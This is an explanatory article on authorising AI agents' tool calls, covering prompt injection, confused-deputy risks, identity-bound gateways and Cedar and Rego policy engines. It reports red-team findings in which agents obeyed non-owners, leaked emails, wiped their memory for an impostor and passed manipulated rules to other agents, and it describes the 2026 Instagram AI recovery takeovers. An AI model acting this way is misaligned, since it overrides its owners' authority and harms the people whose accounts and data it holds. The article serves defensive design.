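# Authorising consequential actions by AI agents: policy checks, step-up verification, human approval and draft-only designs

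## What it means to authorise an agent's action

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act on other systems. It might look up an order, send an email, issue a refund or deploy software. Some of these actions are consequential, meaning that they are costly, hard to reverse, or harmful to someone if they are wrong. A consequential action needs authorisation before it goes ahead, which is a decision about whether the requester (the person, program or other agent whose message asks for the action) may have this action done to this object now. Operating systems and banks have made such decisions in software for decades, mostly by applying fixed rules to fixed commands. Authorisation is harder for an agent because a language model chooses the command by interpreting text, some of which strangers wrote.

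Consider an online shop whose agent answers customers and processes supplier invoices. Four requests reach it:

- (A) change the email address on a customer's account;
- (B) refund $40 to the original card;
- (C) refund $4,000 to a new bank account;
- (D) pay a supplier's invoice whose text tells the agent to use a different account from the one on file.

All four requests may be honest, since people do change email addresses, cancel cards and switch banks, but a mistake would do more harm in some cases than in others. A moves no money, but whoever receives an account's email can often reset its password. B would lose the shop $40 at most, and the money goes back where it came from. C sends a hundred times as much to an account the shop has never paid before. D may come from an honest bookkeeper, but the document is suspect.

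### From message to effect

In request B, the shop's developer has given the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. The model receives the customer's message together with that list and the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. It can answer in prose or with a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with stated arguments. Here the call names a refund function and gives an order number and the amount 40. The call does not move any money by itself, because the model, in the words of Anthropic's *How tool use works*, "never runs anything on its own". The shop's code reads the call, contacts the payment processor and returns the outcome to the model, which then writes a reply or makes another call. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same loop and includes refunds for lost orders among its example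 tools. For a few tools, such as web search, the model's provider runs the code on its own servers, and the developer usually sees the call only afterwards.

Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that prove an identity or carry a permission. The customer has a login to the shop. The model needs no credential because it only produces text. The shop's code holds the key to the payment processor, which acts on any request that arrives with that key. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, point out that possession of a static key is enough to authorise a call, so the service receiving it cannot distinguish a call the key's owner intended from one an attacker induced. Tokens that a user delegates to an application are narrower, but a permission to send email still does not specify the recipient or the task. If the shop's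 key covers both refunds and payouts, B and C look equally legitimate to the processor.

So the shop has to decide whether to allow the action after the model emits the tool call and before the shop's code runs it. Surapani and colleagues recommend treating the model's output as an input to authorisation and never as the decision. The enforcement point is the place where software stops an action or lets it through.

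Common toolkits for building agents limit which tools a model can call, but by default they don't check the values inside a call against a rule and refuse the call if it fails. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, found this in the public source code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, where developers have to add such a check themselves. Without one, if a refund tool accepts any well-formed amount and destination, the model decides how much to refund and where to send it. Mellafe Zuvic built a product to fill this gap and so has a stake in the finding, but anyone can check it against the public code. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in their survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, also distinguish the tools an agent is able to invoke from those it is authorised to invoke.

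Ordinary code removes some of the risk. OpenAI advises developers not to have the model fill in arguments that the application already has. If the customer picked an order from a menu, for example, the code should supply the order number. OpenAI gives this advice for reliability, but it also stops any message from making the model refund a different order. The shop could likewise fix the destination of B by letting the refund function pay only the original card.

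### Authentication, authorisation and approval

Security engineers call an entity that can hold permissions and answer for their use a principal. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, call it "the unit of accountability". In the shop, the customer, the bookkeeper and the company are all principals. The agent is one too if the shop gives it its own identity.

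Authentication verifies who a principal is. When a customer signs in with a password and a code from their phone, the shop has reason to believe that request A comes from the account's owner rather than from someone who only knows the owner's name.

Authorisation determines which of that principal's requests may be carried out. If the same customer, still signed in, asks for a refund on a neighbour's order, the shop knows who is asking but still refuses the request.

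Approval is an explicit yes from an authorised reviewer to one proposed action or a bounded set of actions. The shop might require a finance manager to look at request C and agree that the $4,000 can go to that account.

An action can have one of these without the others. B may need no approval if a written rule already allows small refunds to the original card. A manager's approval of C gives little assurance if nobody checked the customer's identity, or if the person who clicked "approve" had no right to approve payouts. In D, the bookkeeper has signed in and may pay suppliers, but nobody entitled to change the supplier's bank details has agreed to the change.

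### The confused deputy

A program with its own authority can end up using it for someone who lacks it. Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, named this problem with a story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. Staff had also given the compiler a licence to write to its own directory, because it kept usage statistics there, but the same directory held the billing records. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler's licence was valid, and the company lost its billing information.

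Hardy wrote that the compiler "serves two masters". It had authority from both the user who ran it and the company, and no way to indicate which it was using for a given write. The obvious fixes had flaws, since banning output to other directories would have broken legitimate uses and a list of forbidden files would have needed updating for every new sensitive file. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify an object and carry permission to use it. Users would then pass the compiler a capability for the output file, which they could not do for the billing file unless they had a right to it.

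The shop's agent is in the compiler's position. It can refund, pay and edit accounts on the company's authority, and it does so for people who have very little authority themselves. It can misuse that authority without being tricked. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to show all employees' salaries. The user has signed in and is not impersonating anyone, but has no access to the personnel database. The agent has access for its administrative work, so if it runs the query with its own permissions, the user gets the list.

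A smaller version of the problem arises in the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. A tool may give the model an identifier, such as one for a shopping basket, to use in later calls. The specification describes such an identifier as "a name, not a capability", so where callers have to authenticate, the server should check on every call that the caller may use that basket.

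### One stream of text

Hardy's compiler could at least keep its own code apart from the file names that users typed. A language model, by contrast, receives the system prompt, the customer's messages, retrieved documents and the results of earlier tool calls as a single sequence of tokens, the fragments of text that it processes. Labels mark where each part came from, but they do not guarantee that the model will treat the parts differently.

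In prompt injection, someone exploits this by placing text in what the model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. The line about a different account in request D may be an example. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C (2025) describes a job applicant who hides a sentence in a CV telling the screening model to approve it for interview.

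Web developers faced a similar problem with SQL injection, where a visitor types database commands into a form. Parameterised queries prevent this because the database engine never interprets the visitor's input as a command. David C doubts that language models will ever have an equivalent, because a model only predicts the next token from all the text so far, and suggests that developers think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". On this view, developers can reduce the risk and limit the damage, but a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

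Experiments by Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) support the diagnosis. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, they trained classifiers on the internal states of several models to measure which source a model attributes a passage to. Text that sounded like a user registered as user text even when it was labelled as tool output. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate was 2% where this confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest.

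The agent cannot disregard documents, though. To pay the invoice in D, it has to take the amount from the invoice. Zhou and Zhang point out that information can influence a decision without granting authority. The invoice is decent evidence of what the supplier thinks the shop owes, but it gives nobody the right to redirect the payment. David C passes on a rule of thumb from the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that while a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An agent reading a supplier's email could then do only what the supplier could do, and suppliers presumably cannot edit the shop's list of payees.

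### Why the system prompt is not an enforcement point

Three principles from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper recur in the design of agents. Least privilege means that every program and every user should have only the permissions the job requires. Complete mediation means that the system checks that every access to every object is authorised. Failing closed means that the system refuses an action when it cannot complete a check. The paper's broader version of failing closed, "fail-safe defaults", starts from no access and grants it only under stated conditions. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that a mistake that wrongly refuses access soon comes to light, while one that wrongly grants it may go unnoticed in normal use.

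The easiest safeguard for a developer to add is a sentence in the system prompt, such as an order never to send refunds to a new bank account. This does not provide complete mediation, because no software checks the call. The sentence only changes the probability of what the model produces next. *Bounded Agents* (2026) notes that a model can ignore the common instruction "always ask before deleting", and that other text can override it. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, guidance from a non-profit that catalogues software risks, advises against using the system prompt as a security control. An enforcement point has to be outside the model, in the shop's own code or in a policy engine that applies written rules, so that no wording in the conversation can switch it off.

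Such sentences do change behaviour. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, ran 7,500 trials on 15 models with a system prompt that prohibited deletion, while other text in the agent's context called for it. The models issued a delete call in 1.76% of trials. Under a looser system prompt that did not forbid deletion, 29 model endpoints made some delete call in 20.2% of trials on average. The wording of the attacks also differed between the two tests, so the difference cannot all be attributed to the prohibition. A 1.76% failure rate is still a problem for a security control. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 40 of them would have about a 50% chance of getting at least one through.

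Developers also train models to resist manipulation, with some success. In agent tests by Ye and colleagues, standard injections worked at most 2% of the time on all but one model, but a new kind worked 56–70% of the time on the same models. This fits their view that training teaches models to recognise familiar attacks more than to track where text comes from. In Mellafe Zuvic's results for 27 models, where injections posed as part of the task, flagship models attempted the unauthorised action 18.9% of the time on average. Cheaper models, which a shop might pick for a high volume of messages, averaged 60.3%. These were attempts in a sandbox, not actual losses. The averages have no confidence intervals, and rates for individual models ranged from 0% to 100%.

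A resistant model is useful even behind a strict enforcement point, because it sends fewer bad calls to the check, and some bad calls break none of the check's rules. Leong also tested an external monitor that confined deletions to a permitted scope. As expected of a fixed rule, no file outside the scope was deleted in 1,350 sandbox trials. But in 31 of 42 trials, a party with a valid permission induced deletions inside the scope, which a rule about scope cannot distinguish from deletions that somebody wanted.

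Request A depends mostly on who is asking, because only the account's owner may change the address. For B and C, the shop must also decide whether the action is allowed, given the amount, the destination and the order. D can pass both tests and still be wrong, so the shop needs to find out what influenced the action, especially where the account number came from. C may well go to a manager, in which case the shop must establish that the right person agreed to the exact amount ($4,000), order and account.

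## Treating every requester as unverified

The shop cannot tell from the message alone whether request A, the change of email address, really comes from the account's owner. Anyone can type the owner's name, sound worried, claim to work for the shop's fraud team or explain that an old mailbox has stopped working. A shop that treats every requester as unverified grants authority only through an identity that a separate check has established, not because of anything in the message. The check is separate if nothing the requester writes to the agent can change its result.

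An agent can treat every requester as unverified without suspecting them. Most people who write to a shop are who they say they are, and the agent can answer their questions and explain the returns policy without knowing their identity. But it cannot do or reveal anything that depends on the requester being a particular person. The agent can still use what the requester says to work out what they need and which procedure to start.

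### Request A, step by step

Suppose a message asks the shop to change the email address on Dana's account because Dana can no longer open the old mailbox. The shop could handle it like this:

1. Before the model reads the message, the shop's code looks up the login session that the message came through. If the session belongs to Dana's account, the code attaches that account number to the conversation. If nobody has signed in, the requester has no account as far as the shop is concerned, whatever name the message gives.
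2. The model works out what the requester wants and emits a tool call that contains the new address and nothing else. The code adds the account number from the session, so someone who has signed in as Sam can only ever change Sam's address.
3. The enforcement point checks that the session is valid and that its owner may change the address. A thief might be using Dana's unlocked laptop, so the shop may also ask for fresh proof of identity here.
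4. The shop sends a confirmation link to the old address, or to another contact point that Dana registered earlier. It also sends a code to the new address.
5. Once the requester has used both, the shop's code makes the change and notifies the old address.

Of the link and the code in step 4, only the link connects the requester to the account. The code is there to catch typing errors. It shows only that the requester can read mail at the new address, which a thief who created that mailbox this morning could also do.

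Without a login, the process stops at step 1. The agent can then only start account recovery, in which the shop's code sends a reset link to the address on file. Neither the agent nor the requester can choose the destination. This protects Dana from strangers, but it also leaves Dana locked out if the old mailbox really is gone.

### The Instagram takeovers of 2026

In December 2025, Meta announced that it was testing an AI support assistant, first on Facebook. According to an update to Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025), by March 2026 the assistant could reset passwords, and Meta had begun offering it to people who could not log in, starting with selected cases in the US and Canada. A company has less evidence of identity for these users than for any others.

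On 31 May 2026 Meta discovered that outsiders had been using an AI-assisted recovery tool for Instagram to reset the passwords of accounts they did not own. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general, describes the failure. Locked-out users could ask the tool to send a reset link to an email address they gave. The system should have rejected any address that did not match the one on the account. Because of a bug, it sent reset links to addresses that had no connection with the account.

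According to Krebs on Security (2026), the attackers briefly defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force with pro-Iranian images. They also claimed to have taken short account names with a resale value of more than half a million dollars. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* also names the cosmetics chain Sephora as a victim. Its title suggests that the attackers did not need an elaborate story.

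The breach listing in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) gives a total of 20,225 people affected, 30 of them in Maine, and dates the breach to 17 April, about six weeks before Meta discovered it. Whittaker's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (2026) reports that Meta notified "at least 20,225" people. However, Meta's letter to Nebraska describes the state's count of 37 as an upper bound, because some people who used the reset links may have been the real account owners. If Meta counted the national total the same way, it may be somewhat too high. The start date is also uncertain, because MacRumors (2026) relayed a 404 Media report that hackers had known of the weakness since March.

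Two-factor authentication, which requires a code or a device as well as a password at login, limited the damage. Meta wrote that outsiders could log in after a reset only if the owner had not turned it on. According to Krebs on Security, the hackers who published a video of the method also said that it failed against protected accounts. An early MacRumors report, however, said that the assistant appeared to have bypassed two-factor authentication in some cases. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* reported only that attackers could request resets on protected accounts. A reset alone does not let anyone into a protected account, which may explain some of the confusion. Meta's total covers only accounts without two-factor authentication, so it cannot show whether any protected accounts were breached.

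Meta disabled the support tool on the day of the discovery and cancelled every outstanding reset link that the faulty code had produced. It required a security check on the affected accounts and told their owners to reset their passwords. It also promised to fix the address check before relaunching the tool and to review similar recovery systems on its other platforms. Whittaker noted reports that takeovers were continuing a few days after the discovery.

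### A missing comparison

Meta wrote in the letter that "the tool itself worked properly and functioned as intended" and blamed a bug in "a separate code path". This is a plausible description of the mechanism. Comparing two email addresses takes very little code, and if the comparison had worked, no stranger would have received a link, however persuasive the request. A more suspicious model would have been a poor substitute for that check, because a locked-out owner and a thief can send word-for-word the same request. An ordinary web form with the same bug would have had the same vulnerability.

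The statement is less convincing as a defence of the tool. Meta had built a system in which an unverified person could supply a destination in conversation and the exchange could end in a password reset, with only one comparison to prevent the obvious abuse. Meta was also describing its own breach to a regulator, and outsiders cannot inspect the code to check what it said.

Press accounts of the request differ slightly from Meta's. In the videos that 404 Media and Krebs on Security described, the attacker asked the assistant to link a new email address to the account, and a code then went to that address. If linking a new address was a feature, the comparison in Meta's letter could not have protected it, because a new address is supposed to differ from the old one. Such a feature needs other proof of ownership. MacRumors reported that Meta seemed to be relying on location, and Meta's December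 announcement mentioned recognising familiar devices and locations. A familiar location is weak evidence because a requester can fake it.

Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that attackers can trick AI bots just as they trick human support staff. However, persuading either one gains an attacker nothing if the software will only send reset links to the address on file. Dan Moore of FusionAuth, which sells identity software, said in comments published by CPO Magazine that the case showed why authorisation is a harder problem for AI agents than authentication. But authentication failed here too, because nothing had established that the requester owned the account.

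### Agents that obeyed strangers

Meta's case shows what happens when a check in ordinary code fails. The agents studied in *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) often had no such check, so the model had to determine whom to obey. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break six agents running on OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal assistants. Four agents used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine, email account and access to the chat service Discord, and each had a human owner. Non-owners had no administrative authority.

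The agents did most of what non-owners asked, as long as it did not look harmful. They ran commands, moved files and disclosed emails for people their owners had never mentioned. In one exchange, a non-owner who claimed to be short of time obtained a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to that person, and then the full text of nine. The agents refused some requests that looked suspicious. One declined to arrange a meeting between a stranger and its owner, but gave the stranger the owner's private email address.

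The agents judged requests by how they looked rather than by whether the requester was entitled to the information. Another agent refused a non-owner's direct request for a Social Security number in its owner's email, but when the same person asked for the full emails, it handed them over with the number included. An identity check would have blocked both requests because neither came from the owner, and the agent would not have needed to recognise which information was sensitive.

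Many designs require an agent to ask for confirmation before a drastic action, but this does not help when the agent asks someone who has no right to approve it. In one case, a non-owner wanted an agent to delete an email containing a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting single emails, so it proposed resetting its whole email setup and went ahead once the non-owner confirmed. The reset removed the agent's email connection, which the owner had to reinstall, but left the email in the mailbox on the provider's server.

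Social pressure also worked. After one agent named researchers in a public post without their consent, one of the researchers rejected each of its apologies and demanded more. The agent deleted names from its memory and eventually agreed to leave the server, but it reversed the decision to leave after a single message from its owner.

The clearest evidence on identity comes from attempts to impersonate an owner called Chris. A non-owner changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and repeated requests that the agent had already refused. The agent detected that the account's user ID, which doesn't change with the display name, was not the owner's, and it refused again. The same person then opened a new private channel, where the agent had no record of the earlier exchange. There the agent accepted the display name, deleted the files that held its memory and settings, and let the impostor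 reassign administrative access.

The agent could have detected the impostor in both channels by comparing Discord user IDs, but it did so in only one. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's user ID into the agent's instructions, which would make the agent more likely to compare IDs. Enforcing the check in code would ensure that the ID is compared every time, before any privileged command reaches a tool.

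In another case, two agents reached the right conclusion on poor evidence. A researcher emailed them claiming to be their real owner, Andy, and said an impostor had taken over Andy's email and Discord accounts. Both agents suspected a trick and refused to cooperate. To check, they messaged Andy's Discord account to ask whether he still controlled it, and received a reply that he did. If the story had been true, the impostor would have given the same answer. A check on a suspect account has to use something outside that account, such as a phone number the owner registered earlier.

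These case studies do not show how often agents fail. Shapira and colleagues set out to prove that such failures exist, for which one example is enough, and they did not record every unsuccessful attack. Several researchers tried and failed to impersonate the owner before one succeeded. The set-up was also permissive, since the agents had unrestricted access to the command line and could edit their own instructions, and a shop would be unwise to allow either.

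### Tying each message to a caller

An identity-bound gateway makes the comparison for every message and every action. Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, describes one that runs on a separate machine, where the agent can neither read nor change the rules. Each user has a secret key. When the user sends a message, their software calculates a tag:

tag = HMAC(user's key; user ID, session ID, hash of the message, nonce, time)

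HMAC is a standard function that combines a secret key with data to produce a short code, called a tag, which nobody can feasibly produce without the key. The hash is a fingerprint of the message, so changing a word invalidates the tag. The nonce is a random value that the system accepts only once.

The gateway recalculates the tag with its own copy of the key. It rejects the message if the tags differ, if the nonce has appeared before, or if the time is off by more than 300 seconds (the default). The nonce and time checks stop an attacker from recording a valid message and sending it again. The first valid message ties the session to its sender, and the gateway rejects anyone else who tries to join.

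Each tool call the agent makes must carry the identifier of the latest verified message. The gateway looks up who sent that message and applies that person's permissions, which cover the tools they may use, the arguments they may supply and how often they may call. If Sam sends the shop a message that begins "This is Dana", the gateway still treats the resulting call as Sam's, because Sam's key produced the tag.

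An ordinary login session already gives the shop much of this. Signing each message ties the action more closely to a recent human request, because a call is valid only for a limited time after a verified message. A long-lived session token would let an agent keep acting long after the customer had left.

Kodathala both built the gateway and ran the tests. In the first test, 15 models faced eight attacks adapted from *Agents of Chaos*, five times each. A model failed an attack if it made the dangerous call in any run. Among the models that completed the test, Fable 5 resisted all eight attacks, while DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash resisted three. Opus 4.8, the most expensive model, resisted four. With the gateway in place, none of the dangerous calls got through, and the decision took at most 0.03 milliseconds. Kodathala acknowledges that a rule denying a tool to non-owners will unsurprisingly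 block them from using it. The more useful result is that the outcome no longer depended on which model was used.

A second test tried to isolate the effect of checking identity. Kodathala judged that nine of the eleven main cases in *Agents of Chaos* were within the gateway's scope, and the gateway blocked all nine. A version that checked only the arguments of each call blocked four. In the other five, impostors used tools in ways that would have been acceptable from the owner. A rule that ignores the requester's identity has to allow such a call for everyone or forbid it for everyone. The comparison used Kodathala's own simplified versions of rival designs, so it is stronger evidence that checking identity helps than that this product is better than its competitors.

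The third test shows a limit of identity checks. On the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection, the gateway used a list of known payees to block all seven calls that would have served the attacker. The identity check could not have caught them, because the agent follows text hidden in a document while working for a user who has genuinely signed in. The list also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, and the share of ordinary tasks that the agents completed fell from 100% to 80%. Request C would fail the same rule even if the customer were honest, because it involves a new bank account.

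The gateway protects only the tools that the agent reaches through it. When Kodathala left the built-in tools of two agent frameworks switched on, the model used those for the sensitive action instead of the gateway. Removing the duplicate tools, or keeping all credentials on the gateway's side, prevents this. A valid tag also proves only that someone had the key. Dana may lose the key along with the phone, and a thief who has the phone unlocked may be able to use it.

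### Requests from other agents

Some requesters are programs. A customer's AI assistant might request a refund from the shop's agent, or the shop's returns agent might tell its payments agent that a manager has approved request C. These messages are often fluent and use the right internal terms, but they carry no more authority than the same words from a stranger, because the sender may have misunderstood its instructions or someone may have manipulated it.

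Shapira and colleagues saw manipulation spread from one agent to others. A non-owner persuaded an agent to follow rules in an online document that the non-owner could still edit. The agent then shared the document with a second agent without being asked. It also followed the altered rules by sending another agent an email meant to make that agent shut down. Kodathala's gateway treats messages from other agents as untrusted text and takes authority only from the latest verified message.

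The shop therefore needs to know which program is calling on a customer's behalf and whether Dana, the customer, has given it permission to act. The program can prove its identity with its own credential. To show permission, it can present a delegation token, a signed record that Dana has let it do certain things for a certain time. The assistant can do at most what Dana could do, and less if the token is narrower. A delegation token is not enough on its own. In Kodathala's comparison, delegation tokens without rules about arguments blocked none of the nine cases, though Kodathala notes that they are meant to work alongside a policy engine.

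When the payments agent receives the message "a manager approved this" from another of the shop's agents, its code should look up the approval in the system where managers record approvals rather than accept the message as proof.

Agents can also help each other be careful. In *Agents of Chaos*, one agent warned another that a researcher had made the same suspicious request to both, and the second agent adopted a stricter policy. Such a warning is a good reason to slow down or refuse, but agreement between agents is a much weaker reason to go ahead. For example, the two agents that questioned Andy's identity reassured each other, but both were relying on the same Discord account.

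### Owners who are locked out

Strict checks can shut out legitimate users as well as thieves. People lose phones, change jobs and forget which mailbox they used ten years ago, and a rule that sends reset links only to the address on file locks them out. They are hard to tell apart from thieves because both groups tend to write from an unfamiliar device, have no access to the old mailbox and want the matter settled quickly.

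Being locked out of an account does serious harm to its real owner. In March 2024, 41 US state attorneys general asked Meta to do more for people whose accounts had been taken over. Their letter, published by the National Association of Attorneys General (2024), quotes the owner of a blocked Instagram business account whose attempts to reach the company had all failed. The Maryland Attorney General had received over 300 complaints in a year from people unjustly locked out of Facebook or Instagram. According to Engadget's *41 state attorneys general tell Meta to fix their customer support*, even well-known creators could struggle to reach a human employee without a personal contact at the company. An assistant that could restore access in minutes was a reasonable response.

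Looser checks can also harm owners, because every successful takeover locks one out of their account. Some victims of the 2026 attacks told 404 Media that they had no way to reach a human about their problem. A recovery system has to let owners back in without giving their accounts to anyone who tells a plausible story.

One way is to make recovery slow. The shop could accept a request to move Dana's account to a new address but wait three days before acting on it, and meanwhile notify every contact point on file and offer a way to object. This would give Dana time to stop a request made by someone else, though it would also delay a genuine one. The delay would be intolerable for someone whose business runs through the account, so the shop might restore harmless functions at once, such as tracking an order, and hold back refunds and stored payment details until the three days are up.

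The notice and the delay depend on each other. Jane Wong, a security researcher and former Meta employee who lost an Instagram account in the 2026 attacks, told reporters that the password changed without Wong's knowledge amid repeated reset attempts that day. An alert is far more useful if it arrives before the change and lets the owner block it, though some owners won't read it in time. A thief who controls the old mailbox could also object in order to block the real owner, so the safer response to an objection is to freeze the change and pass the case to a person.

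Human reviewers handling account recovery can use evidence that an automated rule cannot weigh, such as past orders, a call to a phone number registered years ago or an identity document. Human review is slow and expensive, which matters more to a company with billions of users than to a shop with a few lost accounts a week. Attackers have also long tricked support staff, and even evidence that looks stronger can fail. MacRumors reported that attackers had used AI to get past the selfie check that Meta sometimes required. Reviewers should therefore work from a fixed list of acceptable evidence, use only contact details that were on file before the request, and be unable to waive the delay alone.

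The agents that received the email from the supposed Andy could not offer such a route. The researcher offered a photograph and answers to personal questions, and one agent replied that it could not accept methods of proof that the requester controlled. That reasoning was sound, but it would have left the real Andy with no way to regain access. The shop's agent could refuse on the same grounds and still help Dana by opening a recovery case, explaining the wait and collecting the documents for the person who will decide.

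## Policy engines outside the model

A verified login establishes who is asking for a refund, but the shop still has to decide how much the agent may pay out and to which account. A policy engine makes these decisions by applying written rules to each proposed action. It returns allow, deny or escalate; escalate means the action must wait for stronger proof of identity or a person's approval.

### One check from start to finish

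For request B, the $40 refund to the original card, the check runs as follows:

1. The model emits a tool call that names the refund function, the order and the amount.
2. The enforcement point intercepts the call before it reaches the payment processor and sends the engine a question. The question has four parts: the caller (the account from the login session), the action (a refund), the object (the order) and the context, meaning any other facts the rules need, such as the amount, the destination and the date.
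3. The engine evaluates the rules against these facts and returns an answer.
4. On "allow", the enforcement point forwards the call. On "escalate", it holds the call. On "deny", it returns an error to the model, which can explain the refusal to the customer or try something else. If the engine doesn't respond, the enforcement point refuses the call.
5. The enforcement point logs the question, the answer, the rule that decided it and the time.

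The question in step 2 now has a standard format, the AuthZEN Authorization API, which divides it into subject, action, resource and context. The API became a final specification in January 2026, according to *Authorizing MCP tool calls at the gateway or inside the proxy* (Baran, 2026), written for Cerbos, which sells a policy engine and contributes to the AuthZEN working group. The shared format lets an organisation replace its engine without rewriting every enforcement point. The standard does not specify where the enforcement point sits or how the engine gets its facts.

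The account number comes from the login session and the price from the order database, so both are more reliable than the amount, which the model wrote. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* makes the same distinction between a customer's tier, which comes from the login token, and an order quantity, which comes from the tool call.

A rule can safely limit a value that the model supplies. If the limit is $100 and the model enters 4,000, the engine refuses the call. If the model enters 40, the shop pays out $40, provided that its code sends the payment processor the same number the engine checked. But it is not safe for a rule to depend on the model to report facts such as a manager's approval.

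### A policy for two refunds

The shop's refund policy might read:

1. Permit a refund if the caller owns the order, the money goes back to the card that paid for it, and the amount is at most $100.
2. Escalate a refund if the caller owns the order but the amount is over $100 or the destination is new.
3. Forbid any refund that would bring the total refunded on an order above the price paid, whatever the other rules say.
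4. Deny everything else.

Suppose the customer in B paid $60 for the order and has received no refund. All three conditions of rule 1 hold and rule 3 does not apply, so the engine allows the refund. If Sam signs in and asks for a refund on Dana's order, rules 1 and 2 both fail and the engine denies the request.

Request C, for $4,000 to a new bank account, fails rule 1 on both the amount and the destination. If the order cost $4,000, rule 2 applies and the engine escalates the request. If the order cost $3,000, rule 3 applies and the engine denies the refund without asking a manager.

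### Cedar and Open Policy Agent

Cedar is an open-source language that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, developed for authorisation rules. Rules 1 and 3 could look like this in Cedar, where the principal is the caller and the resource is the object:

```
permit (
  principal is Customer,
  action == Action::"Refund",
  resource is Order
)
when {
  resource.owner == principal &&
  context.destination == resource.originalCard &&
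  context.amount <= 100
};

forbid (
  principal,
  action in [Action::"Refund", Action::"RequestApproval"],
  resource is Order
)
when {
  context.amount + resource.alreadyRefunded > resource.pricePaid
};
```

Cedar denies any request that no permit rule matches, so rule 4 needs no code. A matching forbid rule overrides every permit rule, so a colleague could add a generous rule for loyal customers without lifting the cap in rule 3. The order of the rules makes no difference, unlike in a list where the first match wins. Cedar also has no loops and stores nothing between requests, so an evaluation always finishes, and in common cases evaluation time grows only in proportion to the size of the policy.

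Cedar returns only allow or deny. To get "escalate", the shop's code can run a second check after a denial, on whether the caller may submit the refund for approval. The forbid rule above covers both checks so that an impossible refund never reaches a manager.

Because the language is so restricted, software can turn a set of Cedar rules into mathematical formulas and prove things about them. AWS gives examples of mistakes this analysis finds. One rule requires a customer's tier to be both Gold and Platinum, so it can never permit anything. Another permits discounts on orders of at least 100 items or fewer than 100, which covers every order. The analysis can also compare two versions of a policy. In AWS's example, an editor adds a second condition to an exception that blocked bulk discounts on limited editions. The edit looks stricter but narrows the exception, so an order for 73 limited-edition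 items that the old policy blocked now gets the discount.

Open Policy Agent is a more general open-source engine with its own language, Rego. A Rego policy can return any structured data, so it could return "escalate" directly with a reason. Policy writers also decide how rules combine, so they must write the default denial and the precedence of prohibitions that are built into Cedar. If no rule matches and they have set no default, the result is undefined, and the enforcement point must treat that as a refusal. Neither language suits every rule about an agent's history. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems*, point out that Cedar cannot follow links in a graph of past events, and that Rego has some built-in graph functions but does not let policy writers define their own recursive rules. These limits hardly matter for B and C, but they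 matter more for rules about where an action's data came from.

### Rules drafted from plain English

Amazon sells a service for agents, AgentCore Policy, that uses Cedar. It works at a gateway, a server that passes agents' calls to their tools. Once a developer attaches a policy to the gateway, the gateway blocks every call that no rule permits. When an agent requests a list of tools, the gateway leaves out those that the rules would always deny. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* adds that the service logs every decision for audits.

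Administrators can write the rules in Cedar or describe them in English. If they use English, a language model drafts the Cedar code and ordinary software checks it in two stages. The software first confirms that the rules refer to tools and arguments that exist, then looks for rules that allow everything, deny everything or contain impossible conditions. These findings guide corrections. AWS writes that the process significantly improves the accuracy of the drafts, but gives no figures.

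A draft can pass both stages and still be wrong. Suppose the shop's owner writes "the agent may refund up to $100 to the original card" and the model leaves out the condition about the card. The rule refers to a real tool, allows some requests, denies others and contradicts nothing, but it lets anyone with a recent order send $100 to an account of their choice. The analysis cannot detect the error because it has no independent record of what the owner meant. In a later version of their paper, Palumbo and colleagues warn that a translating model may omit a clause, invent a rule or misstate a condition. They recommend checking that every requirement has a rule and that every rule is based on a requirement. It would also help to run the draft on cases with known answers, such as B, C, a refund of exactly $100 and a refund on someone else's order.

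Surapani and colleagues see a further danger when a model writes the policy that governs it, because the same manipulated text could corrupt both the model and the policy. AgentCore Policy largely avoids this because an administrator commissions the rules before the agent starts work.

The word "policy" also covers looser designs. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM system in which keywords or similar wording can trigger most rules. In the demonstration, a rule blocks a request to delete every contact in a customer database. A paraphrased request gets past that rule, and the deletion is stopped only by a separate check that scans the code the agent has written and waits for a person to confirm. With the policies on, one model's success rate on 26 office tasks rose from 49.2% to 82.3%, but the test did not measure resistance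 to attack.

### Where to put the check

A shop could put the enforcement point in the agent's own process, in a gateway, or in the service that holds the orders or moves the money.

| Placement | What it sees | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hook in the agent's process | The proposed call and, if the developer supplies them, the conversation and earlier calls | Actions that don't pass through the hook; everything, if an attacker controls the process |
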